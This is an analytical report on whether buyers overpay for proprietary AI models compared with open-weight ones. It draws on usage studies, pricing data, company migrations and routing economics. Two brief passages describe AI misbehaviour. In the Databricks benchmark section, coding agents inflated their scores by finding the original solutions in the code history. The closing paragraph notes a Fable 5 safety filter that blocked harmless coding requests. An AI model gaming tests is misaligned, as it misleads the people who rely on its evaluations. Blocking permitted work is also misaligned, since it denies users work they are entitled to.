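- **agent settings**, such as what Claude Code or Codex may do and how it fits into the company's automatic software tests
- **connections to tools and data**, with their passwords and access rules
- **prompts and tests** that the company has adjusted to one model's habits
- **links to other companies' products**

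Taboga sees these costs, along with reliability and integration, as reasons customers have paid several times as much for proprietary tokens. One finance executive in Challapally and colleagues' study expected switching to become prohibitively expensive once the company had taught a system its workflows. Challapally and colleagues predicted that many enterprises would be locked into one vendor within about 18 months. So far, gateway traffic has moved between models much faster than that, but gateway customers can switch more easily than other customers.

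Standard interfaces have removed much of the programming work. Many hosts accept requests in the same format as OpenAI's API, so developers can often switch providers by changing the web address, key and model name in their program. Moonshot's testing tool works this way. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does something similar for tools. A company connects its database once, and any compatible agent can use the connection. Carey reports that monthly downloads of MCP's development kits grew from 2 million to 97 million in 16 months. Automated systems probably account for many of these, but there were also more than 10,000 active MCP servers.

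A model-neutral harness lets a team keep its settings and working habits when it changes models. Dubach showed in July that even Anthropic's Claude Code can run Kimi K3. But a harness that works with every model may not get the best performance from any of them, as the laboratory in Mozilla's example found when it adapted its harness to its own model.

Permissions are harder to move. MCP has largely solved how to prove who is making a request, but according to Carey there is still no portable standard for what an agent may do unattended. A company that lets one agent issue refunds of up to $100 may have to set that rule again in another harness and test whether the new model follows it.

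A company that switches models also has to adjust and recheck its prompts and tests, because the new model may respond differently to the same instruction. Suppose this takes $12,000 of engineers' time. The company would recover that cost in two months if the open-weight model saved $6,000 a month, but at $200 a month it would take five years, and by then the company would probably have replaced the model several times.

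## Do buyers pay too much for proprietary models?

Some buyers probably pay too much, but nobody knows how many. The most widely quoted estimate, from *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025), is that buyers could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by moving to open-weight models that were cheaper and scored higher on standard tests. The true saving would probably have been much smaller, because the calculation leaves out several things buyers care about and seems to overstate the size of the market.

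### What Nagle and Yue found

Nagle, at MIT, and Yue, at Georgia Tech, collected daily data on the use and price of models on OpenRouter from May to September 2025. They added test scores from Artificial Analysis and from the voting site LM Arena. Nagle was also chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which promotes open source software.

| | Proprietary | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 79% | 21% |
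| Share of revenue | 96% | 4% |
| Average price per million input tokens | $1.86 | $0.23 |

Open-weight tokens cost 87% less than proprietary ones in this study, so proprietary tokens cost about eight times as much, not "87% more" as Eastwood writes. Measured by revenue, which also includes output, they cost about six times as much.

The difference in test scores was much smaller. On the science test GPQA, open-weight models averaged 89.6% of the proprietary models' score. They were also catching up faster. For each week, Nagle and Yue took the best proprietary score and measured how long an open-weight model took to match it. The average on GPQA fell from 27 weeks in the first half of 2024 to 17 in the second half and 13 in the first half of 2025. The lag in general use is probably longer than 13 weeks, since it tends to be longer on private tests.

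### Do comparable models get the same use?

Nagle and Yue used a regression to compare models with similar prices and scores. A regression estimates how each characteristic of a model relates to its use when the other characteristics stay the same:

log(tokens) = a × log(price) + b × test scores + c × openness + constant + unexplained part

They fitted the equation to data for July 2025, using 82 to 264 models depending on which test scores they included. The value of c, which measures the difference between open-weight and proprietary models, ranged from about −1.0 to −2.1. The equation uses natural logarithms, so an open-weight model processed between e^−1.0 = 0.37 and e^−2.1 = 0.12 times as many tokens as a comparable proprietary one, or 63% to 88% fewer.

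Open-weight models differ from proprietary ones in brand, reliability and the tools that developers have built around them. The equation can't separate these differences from openness, so Nagle and Yue do not claim that openness itself puts buyers off. The result is also less certain than the range suggests. When they allowed scores and prices to affect the two kinds of model differently, c was still negative but no longer statistically significant.

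The average open-weight model may also be used less because there are more of them. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, counted 434 open-weight and 217 proprietary models that had appeared on OpenRouter by December 2025. If each group had half of all tokens, the average open-weight model would get half as many as the average proprietary one.

### From one gateway to $24.8 billion

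To put a value on the difference, Nagle and Yue simulated a mass switch. For each week from June to August 2025, they moved all of a proprietary model's users to an open-weight model if one was cheaper and scored higher, and otherwise left them where they were. Alibaba's Qwen 235B, for example, scored 75% on GPQA and cost $0.18 per million tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 67% and cost $2.00.

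They repeated the simulation with four tests and three ways of choosing the replacement: the highest score, the lowest price or the best ratio of score to price. On average, 79% of proprietary tokens would have moved. The average price would have fallen from $1.72 to $0.50 per million tokens, and the average test score would have risen by 14%. Nagle and Yue then went from this result to a figure for the whole world:

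| Step | Result | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Move users to cheaper models with higher scores | spending falls by 70.6% (median) | a higher score means the model is at least as good for the user's work |
| Apply this to 14 weeks of OpenRouter revenue ($49 million) | $34 million saved | switching is free, and users need the same number of tokens |
| Extend to a year ($182 million) | $128 million saved | the summer is typical of the year |
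| Estimate the world market for 2025 | $35.1 billion | spending grows exponentially |
| Apply the 70.6% to the world market | $24.8 billion saved | OpenRouter's customers are typical of all buyers |

The fourth step is weaker than it looks because its result depends on the assumed growth curve. Nagle and Yue fitted an exponential curve to Menlo Ventures' market estimates of $3.5 billion for 2024 and $8.4 billion for the first half of 2025. This gives another $26.7 billion for the second half, or $35.1 billion for the year. Linear growth from the same data would give a market of $21.2 billion for the year and a saving of $15.0 billion.

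Demirer and colleagues read Menlo's figures differently, describing spending as rising from $3.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $8.4 billion by the middle of the year. These appear to be yearly rates rather than six-month totals. If the rate kept growing at that pace, the market was worth about $9.5 billion in 2025, and the saving would have been $6.7 billion.

Another of Nagle and Yue's figures supports the smaller market estimate. They put OpenAI's API revenue in mid-2025 at $2.0–2.4 billion a year. That would be almost a quarter of a $9.5 billion market but only about 6% of a $35.1 billion market, which is very little for one of the largest suppliers. But their two alternative methods, which scale up from Google's token counts and OpenAI's revenue, gave even larger estimates of $42.7 billion and $60.4 billion. Both methods assume that the company's share of OpenRouter matches its share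 of the world market, and OpenAI's share of OpenRouter was unusually low.

### What the scores and prices leave out

Three of the four tests in the simulation cover general knowledge, science questions and programming puzzles, and the fourth uses people's votes on chat answers. None measures how well an agent works in a large software project, although programming was the most common use of OpenRouter. Aubakirova and colleagues found that programming and related technical work made up more than 80% of Claude's tokens there. A model that solves more contest puzzles than Claude may still be worse at finding a bug among thousands of files.

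The simulation also compared models on one test at a time, so an open-weight model could replace a proprietary one by scoring higher in science, even if it was worse at programming. Fewer users would have switched if the replacement had to score higher on all four tests.

**Token use** also affects the saving, because open-weight models may need more tokens for the same job. With the simulated prices, a replacement that used twice as many tokens would cost $1.00 for work that used to cost $1.72, so the saving would fall from 71% to 42%. At 3.4 times as many tokens, there would be no saving.

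Customers of proprietary models also pay less than list prices suggest. Nagle and Yue priced all input at the full rate, with no discount for caching. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's list price was $3 per million input tokens and more for output. Aubakirova and colleagues, who included caching, found that customers paid an average of $1.96 per million tokens for input and output combined. Some hosts of open-weight models also offer caching discounts, so the effect on the price gap depends on how much each kind of customer uses the cache.

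The $24.8 billion figure leaves out the cost of switching, as Nagle acknowledged to Eastwood. It also assumes that hosts could take on the extra work without raising their prices. If 79% of proprietary tokens had moved to open-weight models, those models' share of OpenRouter traffic would have risen from about 21% to 84%. Even with no growth in total traffic, their hosts would have needed roughly four times the capacity. A similar move across the whole market would probably have caused shortages at first.

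OpenRouter handled about 1% of the market or less. Nagle and Yue reply that its customers are more willing than most to try open-weight models, so other buyers probably use them even less. That is a good argument about how much other buyers use open models, but not about how much they could save by switching. A bank that buys Claude under a contract with audits and legal guarantees is paying partly for protections that a programmer on OpenRouter may not need.

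Buyers could have saved some of the money by switching to other proprietary models. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that many people were using old proprietary models when newer ones were both better and cheaper, but they do not calculate how much of the saving this accounts for. In Aubakirova and colleagues' data, Google's proprietary Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.15 per million tokens, less than half the price of the open-weight DeepSeek V3.

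Nagle and Yue also ran the simulation in reverse, moving users of open-weight models to the cheapest proprietary model that was at least as good. Those users would have paid only $350 million to $1.23 billion more a year worldwide. The increase is small partly because cheap proprietary models already existed. But Google might charge more for those models if it had no open-weight competitors. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, models a market in which a proprietary seller's best response to open-weight competition is to cut prices for its mid-range customers. Those customers save money without using an open-weight model, so the reverse simulation does not count their savings.

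### Reasonable preferences and poor information

Nagle and Yue do not conclude that buyers waste $24.8 billion. They describe it as the value that buyers implicitly place on everything other than price and test scores. Some of their possible explanations are reasonable preferences:

- proprietary models may be better in ways the tests miss, such as style, safety or making fewer things up
- switching takes work
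- an established supplier is easier to hold responsible when something goes wrong
- a company may want access to models from several suppliers
- a foreign model or an unfamiliar host may be a security risk
- some companies use open-weight models for development or later improvements, not for the first version of a product

The others involve poor information or excessive caution:

- buyers may not know that a cheaper and better model has come out
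- they may choose a famous brand because it feels safer
- they may believe that an open-weight model makes their data public
- they may think that a Chinese model sends data to China even when an American host runs it

Buyers who pay extra for a reason in the first list aren't necessarily paying too much, but those who pay extra because of a mistake in the second list probably are, and could save money by learning more. Nagle and Yue had no data showing how much each explanation contributes.

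Caution about brands doesn't fit neatly into the second list. Nagle and Yue compare it to the saying that nobody ever got fired for buying IBM. A manager who switches to a little-known model may save the company $100,000 and get no reward, but may lose the job if the model fails. Even a manager who knew everything about both models could still choose the expensive one. The company would then pay too much, but better information wouldn't help unless the company also changed how it rewards and blames its managers.

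The study shows that open-weight models scored close to proprietary models on public tests, but its list of explanations includes the possibility that those tests miss important differences. The evidence therefore doesn't fully support Nagle's statement to Eastwood that it is a misconception that open-weight models perform worse.

Jesse Zhang, who runs the customer service company Decagon, gives a version of the development explanation that IWB Blog discusses. He argues that companies want the most capable model while they are still working out what a product should do, and that once they know, they can train a smaller open-weight model for the job. About 90% of Decagon's work runs on open models. On this view, proprietary models account for a high share of spending because most companies' AI products are new, and some of the apparent overpayment is the cost of working out what a product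 should do.

### What happens when a new model comes out?

If buyers cared only about scores and prices, a better or cheaper model would quickly take customers from all its rivals. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) tested this by following daily use on OpenRouter around three model releases in early 2025.

Customers adopted all three models within weeks, but the effect on other models varied. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell sharply, while use of DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama hardly changed. Use of Google's cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash grew very quickly with no visible drop in use of rival models, so most of its traffic seems to have been new. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed a similar pattern on a smaller scale.

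Fradkin also found that buyers chose one proprietary model over another that was cheaper and scored higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72.9% on a coding test and cost $1.25 per million input tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 60.4% without its reasoning mode and cost $3, but it was still the most popular model in two large coding apps, Cline and Roo Code. Gemini had been out for less than three weeks when the data ended, so some customers may not have tried it yet. Even so, the example suggests that some of what Nagle and Yue attribute to openness is loyalty to Claude or a quality of Claude that the tests don't measure, though Fradkin couldn't tell which.

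These before-and-after comparisons can mislead if something else happens at the same time, such as a large app joining OpenRouter. But Demirer and colleagues, who expanded Fradkin's work, found the same pattern when Claude 4 Sonnet came out and drew users mainly from Claude 3.7.

They also studied companies that buy models through Microsoft's Azure cloud. When GPT-4o came out in May 2024, the share of companies using the older popular models dropped immediately. These companies were clearly paying attention to new models, though switching was easy because most of the models available to them came from OpenAI. In mid-2025, slightly more than half of the companies on Azure used only one model. Most of the rest did over 90% of their work on one model and apparently used the others for experiments.

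Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that customers often stay with the first model that solves a difficult problem for them. About 40% of the people who began using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still active five months later, a much higher share than among people who started later. This loyalty would slow the mass switch that Nagle and Yue describe, even among buyers who would benefit.

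Buyers seem to match the price of a model to the job. Demirer and colleagues found that OpenRouter's customers used their most capable models for programming and their least capable for translation. They paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens for translation and $1.40 for work on search engine rankings. As models improved during 2025, customers mostly kept paying about the same price per token for better models. These patterns suggest that buyers look at new models and prices at least sometimes.

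### How much does price matter?

Price elasticity is the percentage change in use divided by the percentage change in price that causes it. If a 10% price cut raises use by 5%, the elasticity is about −0.5. Aubakirova and colleagues plotted the price of each model on OpenRouter against its use and found an almost flat line. A model that cost 10% less was used only 0.5–0.7% more. They concluded that demand responds little to price.

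A flat line can also appear when buyers care a great deal about price. Take four models, two basic and two strong:

| Model | Price | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Basic A | $1 | 200 |
| Basic B | $2 | 100 |
| Strong C | $2 | 400 |
| Strong D | $4 | 200 |

Among models of the same quality, those at half the price get twice the use. But stronger models are both more expensive and more popular, which cancels out the effect of price across all four models. A line fitted to them on logarithmic scales, the kind Aubakirova and colleagues used, is exactly flat. The flat line shows that buyers will pay for quality, but it doesn't show what would happen if one seller changed its price.

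The real data contain extreme cases of this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost 38 times as much per token as Qwen 2 7B, a small, old open-weight model, and was used about 9,000 times as much. This is not evidence that raising Qwen's price would have made it more popular.

The estimated effect of price grows when researchers compare more similar products:

| Source | Comparison | Extra use when the price is 10% lower |
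|---|---|---|
| Aubakirova and colleagues | all models | 0.5–0.7% |
| Nagle and Yue | models of the same kind (open-weight or proprietary) | 6% |
| Nagle and Yue | models of the same kind with similar test scores | 12% |
| Demirer and colleagues | open-weight models at all hosts, ignoring model quality | 6% |
| Demirer and colleagues | the same open-weight model, as hosts' prices change | 12% |

Nagle and Yue's two estimates cover different sets of models because many models lack test scores, so quality alone may not explain the difference between them. The last estimate is the most reliable about cause and effect because the weights are the same at every host. It corresponds to an elasticity of −1.11, which means that a host that cuts its price by 10% gets about 12% more traffic but only about 1% more revenue.

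That estimate doesn't show how many Claude customers would leave if Anthropic raised its prices. Changing hosts is much easier than changing models, and OpenRouter's software often picks the host automatically, partly by price. Demirer and colleagues could not study proprietary models in the same way because those models' prices rarely change and are usually the same at every seller.

Price also affects how much people use AI in total. The simulation assumes that buyers would use the same number of tokens after a 70% fall in price. If the elasticity of total demand were −1, they would use more than three times as many tokens and spend as much as before. They would still benefit by getting more work done, but they would not save the $24.8 billion. Demirer and colleagues believe that total demand responds much less than this in the short run. Over several years it may respond more, as companies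 find new uses for cheap tokens.

In August 2025, xAI launched Grok Code Fast 1, a proprietary model that was free in Roo Code, and within a week it had a large share of OpenRouter's traffic. This suggests that a very low price can attract users quickly. The other leading models kept growing as before, so the free model seems to have attracted new use rather than taken customers from Claude.

### What the shift of 2026 suggests

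By the summer of 2026, open-weight models had 69% of the OpenRouter tokens that Tunguz, in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, could classify as open-weight or proprietary. Prices alone can't explain the change, because open-weight models were already far cheaper in 2025. Easier switching can't explain it either, because OpenRouter's customers could already change models with little effort.

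The models themselves had improved, and use of the new ones rose within weeks of their release. This supports the explanation that the open-weight models of 2025 had weaknesses the tests missed. Many customers who chose proprietary models then may have been right.

Open-weight models did not need to overtake the leaders for this to happen, because for many tasks a model only has to be good enough. Tunguz notes that proprietary models moved further ahead on Arena in early 2026. Aubakirova and colleagues had predicted that buyers would become more price-sensitive as models became more similar in quality. Consumer apps' move from Google to DeepSeek on Vercel's gateway fits that prediction.

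Inattention is a poor explanation for the choices of people who use gateways, because they found the new models quickly and most of them leave a model within months. It may still matter among companies that buy from one supplier and rarely compare prices. The publicity around Kimi K3 may also have corrected some misconceptions about open-weight models, but the model launched in July, after much of the rise in open-weight use.

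Switching costs, legal responsibility and security probably still discourage larger companies from using open-weight models. Few of the companies in Ramp's data were paying for open-weight services in July, even though the same models were available to all of them. Excessive caution would produce the same pattern, so the data do not show how many of the others had good reasons for not doing so.

Zhang's explanation fits the customers who train open-weight models for well-understood jobs, but not the rapid turnover on Vercel's gateway, because companies that had settled on a specialised model would keep it for longer than a few weeks. Wanting several suppliers can explain why many companies add an open-weight model, but not why most of their model spending still goes to proprietary ones.

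Much of the growth in open-weight use also came from new work, since traffic to the big American laboratories' models on OpenRouter kept growing. Interconnects describes coding agents as the first large market in which buyers keep paying much more for a better model. Even among the Claude users on Vercel's gateway who cut back on Fable 5 in August, many chose a cheaper Claude model, so they were willing to switch models over price but still preferred to buy from Anthropic.

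## Which work has moved to open-weight models?

Most of the work that companies have moved to open-weight models is routine and high-volume, such as transcribing calls, answering simple requests, drafting emails and extracting facts from documents. They usually keep their hardest programming, and other work where mistakes are expensive, on proprietary models. Nearly all the evidence comes from companies describing their own successes. Companies have little reason to publicise failed switches, so the published cases probably make switching look easier than it is.

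### AT&T and Tinder

The telecommunications company AT&T processes about 45 billion tokens a day. It runs about 40% of its AI work on open models and plans to reach 70% within a year. These figures come from a Financial Times report of 27 September, cited in *미 기업들, 비용 줄이려 개방형 AI모델로 돌아서* ("US companies turn to open AI models to cut costs") (이, 2026). The share was 20% in May, according to *Corporate America is getting hooked on open-source AI* (Tan, 2026).

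AT&T customises open-weight models to transcribe calls and help with customer service. It uses Nvidia's Nemotron, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and is still assessing the risks of Chinese models. Gergely reports in *The Pulse* that AT&T's programmers use the newest proprietary models to write code, but cheaper open ones for lighter jobs such as summarising submitted code.

Andy Markus, AT&T's chief data and AI officer, told Tan that the company was saving up to 80% on AI costs compared with earlier in the year. Open models alone can't have cut the whole bill by that much if the 40% of work that runs on them used to make up about 40% of the bill. Even free models would then have saved only 40%, and an 80% saving on that work would have cut the whole bill by 32%.

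In PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source* (2026), another AT&T executive said that software that sends easier requests to cheaper models cut the cost of coding and some other advanced tasks by as much as 56%, while quality fell by 2%. Gergely misreads the 56% as a cut in AT&T's whole AI bill. AT&T wants to keep its employees' spending on Anthropic and OpenAI flat, so it is mainly giving new work to open models.

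In January, the dating app Tinder expected to spend about $1 million on AI in 2026. By July it was spending at a rate of $10 million a year, and it has begun to send some requests from non-technical users to open-weight models. Its chief technology officer, Vinay Kuruvila, thinks today's best proprietary models are good enough for about 90% of Tinder's tasks and sees little reason to keep paying for them if open-weight models catch up, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026) ("OpenAI and its rivals are too expensive, big US companies turn to open-source models, and China is the biggest winner"). Tinder has not announced any savings. Its use has grown so much that even if it moved everything to models at an eighth of the price, it would pay $1.25 million a year, more than it had forecast in January for all of 2026.

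### Lindy's move from Claude to DeepSeek

Lindy sells an AI assistant that writes emails, manages calendars and prepares meetings. Its chief executive, Flo Crivello, told CNBC that AI cost the 25-person company more than its staff did, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Lindy ditched Claude entirely for Deepseek*. In May and June 2026, Lindy moved most of its traffic from Claude Sonnet and Gemini to DeepSeek V4 Flash, which it buys from a host in the United States. The cost of that traffic fell by about 90%.

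Crivello announced in a post, which Tunguz quotes, that Lindy had switched "100%" of its traffic. But Škvorc, a Lindy engineer, writes in *Migrating from Claude to DeepSeek* that Claude Sonnet still runs when a user selects it or when the work needs a more capable model.

Lindy made the change in stages:

1. It replayed real tasks on several models and hosts. The same model sometimes scored differently on different hosts.
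2. It adjusted its prompts until DeepSeek scored about as well as the old models.
3. It gave DeepSeek to a small percentage of users, including its own employees, who complain quickly and in detail.
4. It watched automatic quality scores and customer retention as it moved more traffic. Retention takes at least a few weeks to measure, but it can reveal users who are unhappy and simply use the product less.

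Kimi K2.5 had done well in the first stage but failed almost immediately with real users. One user said the assistant seemed to have had brain surgery overnight. This is the closest published example of a company that tried an open-weight model and went back, though Lindy then moved to another open-weight model. Crivello said he would return to Anthropic if it cut its prices, so Lindy switched because of cost, not because it preferred open weights.

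### What the moved work has in common

The work that companies move to open-weight models tends to have three features. There is a lot of it, so a small saving per request adds up. The company can check cheaply whether a result is good. An occasional mistake does little harm, as when a person can correct a transcript later.

Lindy's case fits only partly. The company had plenty of traffic, but there is no simple test for whether an email sounds like its sender. Lindy measured customer retention instead, which made the switch slower. A company with a few hundred users might have too little data to do the same.

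In March, Pinterest was using open models mainly for visual tasks, at less than 10% of the cost of leading proprietary models, according to Fortune (2026). Pinterest can run such tasks in very large numbers, and a poor shopping suggestion does little harm. The cloud data company Snowflake uses a router to reduce the cost of administrative work such as reports and slide presentations, according to The Information.

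Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes open models, says two kinds of company are most interested in them: those in regulated industries that need to keep data on their own machines, and those whose product is past the prototype stage and has enough traffic for costs to matter. *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) gives SmartBear, a software company, as an example of the second kind. SmartBear spent a year and a half finding out what AI could do for it, with little concern for cost, and is now testing whether open-weight models can do the same work for less.

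Many companies haven't moved much work to open-weight models. In August, PwC's chief AI engineer told Kulp that clients often asked about them but that he had not yet seen them used at scale. The work management company Smartsheet was exploring them but still used mostly models from Anthropic and Amazon.

Buyers also avoid the most expensive models when they stay with one supplier. Nolan reports that Fable 5 accounted for only 6% of the tokens businesses in Ramp's data bought from Anthropic in July, and 11.4% of their spending there. Much of the work that doesn't need the best model has therefore moved to cheaper proprietary models, or was on them from the start.

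### Does coding fit?

Coding is a good test of this pattern because programmers use both kinds of model heavily. If it holds, open-weight models should do well on routine changes that automated tests can check, and less well on design decisions whose faults may not appear for months.

*Benchmarking Coding Agents on Databricks' Multi-Million Line Codebase*, by Gaba, Mathur and colleagues, tested agents on real changes that Databricks' engineers had made. The team described the goal of each change to the agent, hid the tests, and ran them once the agent had finished. Some early scores were suspiciously high because agents could find the original solution in the code's history, so the team cut off access to that history.

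| Model | Kind | Cost per task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | open-weight | $1.28 | statistically tied with Opus 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | proprietary | $1.94 | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | proprietary | $2.09 | 81% |

GLM-5.2 handled even the hardest tasks, which doesn't fit the pattern. But the evaluation included only changes that were confined to a few parts of the code and came with good tests, so it left out most open-ended design work. Databricks also sells access to GLM, so it has an interest in a good result, but it has since given the model to its own developers, which suggests that it trusts the result.

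The saving was 34%, far less than Lindy's 90%. GLM-5.2's list prices were 48% lower than Opus 4.8's for cached input and 82% lower for output, so GLM must have used more tokens or read less of its input from the cache.

About a quarter of the requests that Databricks' engineers made to coding agents were simple and about 60% were of medium difficulty, leaving roughly 15% that were hard. Yet the engineers' default models had always been the most expensive.

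Uber's automatic code review is another task that suits a cheaper model. The company tested models on past code changes with known bugs, counting the bugs each model found and the false alarms it raised. The most expensive open-weight model cost $0.30 per review, while the proprietary ones cost $0.50 to $2.50, according to Gergely.

Uber's own account, *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (Medisetty, 2026), reports that its cost per coding session fell 52% with the model held constant, so the saving came from changes such as better caching and shorter prompts. This contradicts Gergely's suggestion that open models were the biggest reason for the fall. A company that switches models and shortens its prompts at the same time can easily credit the new model with too much of the saving.

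Some programmers use open-weight models inside a proprietary product. Tunguz notes that Cursor, a popular coding tool, built its Composer model by training Kimi K2.5 further.

### How routing works

Many companies use both kinds of model and let a program called a router choose between them. A typical router works like this:

1. The company's software sends a request to the router instead of to a particular model.
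2. The router estimates the difficulty of the request, for example from its length and type or by asking a small model to classify it.
3. It passes the request to the cheapest model that it expects to succeed.
4. If the answer fails an automatic check, it tries again with a stronger model. Some routers leave out this step.

Suppose a company makes 1 million requests a month, a proprietary model costs 8 cents per request, and an open-weight model costs 1 cent. Sending everything to the proprietary model costs $80,000. If the router sends 70% of requests to the open-weight model, the company pays $24,000 for the proprietary model and $7,000 for the open-weight one, or $31,000 in total. In general:

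saving = share of spending moved × (1 − price ratio) = 0.70 × (1 − 1/8) = 61%

This formula uses the share of spending, which is often smaller than the share of requests because easy requests tend to be short. If the easiest 70% of requests account for only 40% of spending, the saving falls to 35%. Databricks reports a similar saving from a router it sells. The router reduces the average cost of a task by more than 30%, with about the same quality as the most expensive model, according to *Managing AI Coding Costs at Scale* by Wendell, Bhatia and colleagues.

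The router's mistakes can cost more than the router saves. If the open-weight model fails on 5% of the requests it receives, and the proprietary model would have got them right, routing causes 35,000 additional failures a month.

| | Monthly cost |
|---|---|
| All requests to the proprietary model | $80,000 |
| Routing, no extra failures | $31,000 |
| Routing, failures caught and repeated on the proprietary model | $33,800 |
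| Routing, failures missed at a cost of $1 each | $66,000 |
| Routing, failures missed at a cost of $2 each | $101,000 |

If an automatic test catches the failures, they hardly matter. If nobody catches them, routing loses money once the average failure costs more than $1.40 ($49,000 / 35,000). A bad music recommendation may cost close to nothing, but a wrong refund could easily cost $50. At $50 each, 980 extra failures in 700,000 requests, or 0.14%, would cancel the savings.

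The same reasoning applies to AT&T's figures. If a 2% loss of quality means two more failed tasks in every hundred, and a task used to cost $1, the router saves $56 per hundred tasks, or $28 for each extra failure. The router saves money overall only if a failed task costs AT&T less than $28.

A router can also lose the cached part of a session when it switches models. When a coding session on Claude Opus 4.8 has grown to 200,000 tokens, reading it from the cache for the next step costs about $0.10. GLM-5.2's tokens are much cheaper, but it has no cached copy, so reading the same session at its full input price costs $0.28. Wendell and colleagues describe two ways to avoid this. The router can choose one model for the whole task, or two models can divide the work so that each reads only what it needs.

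At Uber, a strong model breaks up the task and judges the results, and cheaper models carry out well-defined parts. A cheaper model can also do the work itself and call a stronger one for advice when it needs help. In Fireworks AI's *Matching frontier performance through training and harness engineering*, the open-weight GLM-5.1 worked this way on 100 legal tasks, with Claude Opus 4.7 as the adviser. The pair completed 18 tasks for $368, while Opus alone completed 14 for $954. The difference of four tasks could be due to chance, but the difference in cost is too large to be.

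### Fine-tuned models

Open weights let a company fine-tune a model on its own work, which matters more now that OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. Pinterest trains open models on its own data. It told investors that its shopping assistant performs better with these models than with proprietary ones, at less than 8% of the cost per transaction (*Q2 2026 Transcript*, 2026), but it did not publish test results with that claim.

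Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, has published more detail. The company has fine-tuned several open-weight models:

| Base model | Work | Result after fine-tuning | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 100 long legal tasks | 15 completed, against 14 for Claude Opus | $84, against $954 |
| GLM-5.2 | extracting facts from up to 10,000 documents | answers 3.6 points better and citations 12.1 points better than the strongest other models | about a tenth per answer |
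| Qwen3.8 27B | searching a law firm's past work | competitive with leading proprietary models | 90% less per query |
| Kimi K3 | long legal tasks | second place on Harvey's main benchmark | two months of training on about 150 chips |

Extracting facts from documents is the best example of work that suits an open-weight model. A law firm may need the same facts from each of thousands of contracts, and each answer has a fixed format and a citation that someone can check. For its document model, Harvey trained GLM-5.2 to give short, precise answers and to leave a field empty when a question didn't apply to a document.

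Tenet, the last model in the table, is an example of a large fine-tuning project. Harvey prepared about 1,750 practice tasks, each with a short instruction, a folder of client documents and a list of requirements, such as finding a particular risk in a contract. It then trained the model on these tasks with reinforcement learning, using another open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, to grade each attempt. Harvey also rewarded attempts that used fewer tokens, so that improving the model would not make it cost more to run.

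Running 150 of Nvidia's B300 chips for two months takes about 216,000 chip-hours. At $5 to $7 an hour, roughly 20% more than the older B200 rented for in the summer, the computing would cost $1.1–1.5 million. That excludes the cost of engineers, the lawyers who wrote and checked the examples, and earlier experiments.

If this cuts the cost of running the model to a tenth of a proprietary model's, a company that used to spend $1 million a month would recover $1.25 million in about six weeks, while one that spent $10,000 a month would need more than eleven years. Smaller models take far less computing to train, so a company with a narrow task should probably start with one of those.

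Tenet's results are less impressive than its rankings suggest. It completed almost twice as many of the main benchmark's tasks as the original Kimi K3, an increase of nine percentage points. That implies about 10% for the original and just under 20% for Tenet, so a lawyer would still have to correct or finish most of the work. A task counts as completed only if the answer meets all of its requirements, of which there are about 50 on average, so many of the failures may be nearly right.

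On a second benchmark of contract work, Tenet took first place after improving by only two points, the equivalent of one of the test's 50 tasks. Harvey designed both benchmarks and trained Tenet on tasks with the same structure.

Tenet also improved on other companies' tests, which it had not seen in training, and this is better evidence. But on one of them, some of its lead comes from Harvey's harness, the software around the model. That harness raised the original Kimi K3's score from 58.8% to 67.5% before any fine-tuning, and Harvey compared Tenet with scores that other models had achieved in a different harness. Harvey calls Tenet a research preview and has not yet put it into regular use.

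### Data and dependence on suppliers

Some companies choose open-weight models mainly to keep control of their data. Digital Realty, which runs data centres, has built an internal chat system on open-weight models. It also uses proprietary models, choosing between the two by how sensitive the task is, but never sends customer data to an outside frontier model, 机器之心 reports.

A company gets this level of control only if it runs the model on machines it controls, because buying access from a host sends its data outside the company. Many American users of Chinese models buy that access to keep their data in the United States, according to Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026).

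Other companies worry that their supplier will become a competitor. SmartBear cites avoiding this risk as one attraction of open-weight models. Harvey used to depend entirely on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and The Next Web's *Harvey's first in-house model for legal work is here* describes its payments to them as payments to rivals. OpenAI is also one of Harvey's investors. AT&T's Markus does not want the company to be "beholden to any one solution", according to Tiger Brokers' *Why AT&T is Betting Big on Open-Weight AI*.

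A company that holds the weights also decides when its model changes. The Lindy user's complaint about brain surgery shows how noticeable such a change can be.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Proprietary models can become unavailable suddenly, as two did in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected security organisations. Three days later, an American export-control order barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

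The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day. Customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that companies using such models might need ways to check their own users' nationality (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

The damage was probably small for most customers. Few could have built a product around Fable 5 in three days. Anthropic's other models remained available (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026), so a team could go back to Opus 4.8, which cost half as much per token. An order covering all of Anthropic's models, or a model that companies had relied on for a year, would have been much more disruptive.

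When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic had also added a safety filter that blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8. A customer who had tested Fable 5 in its first three days would have had to test it again.

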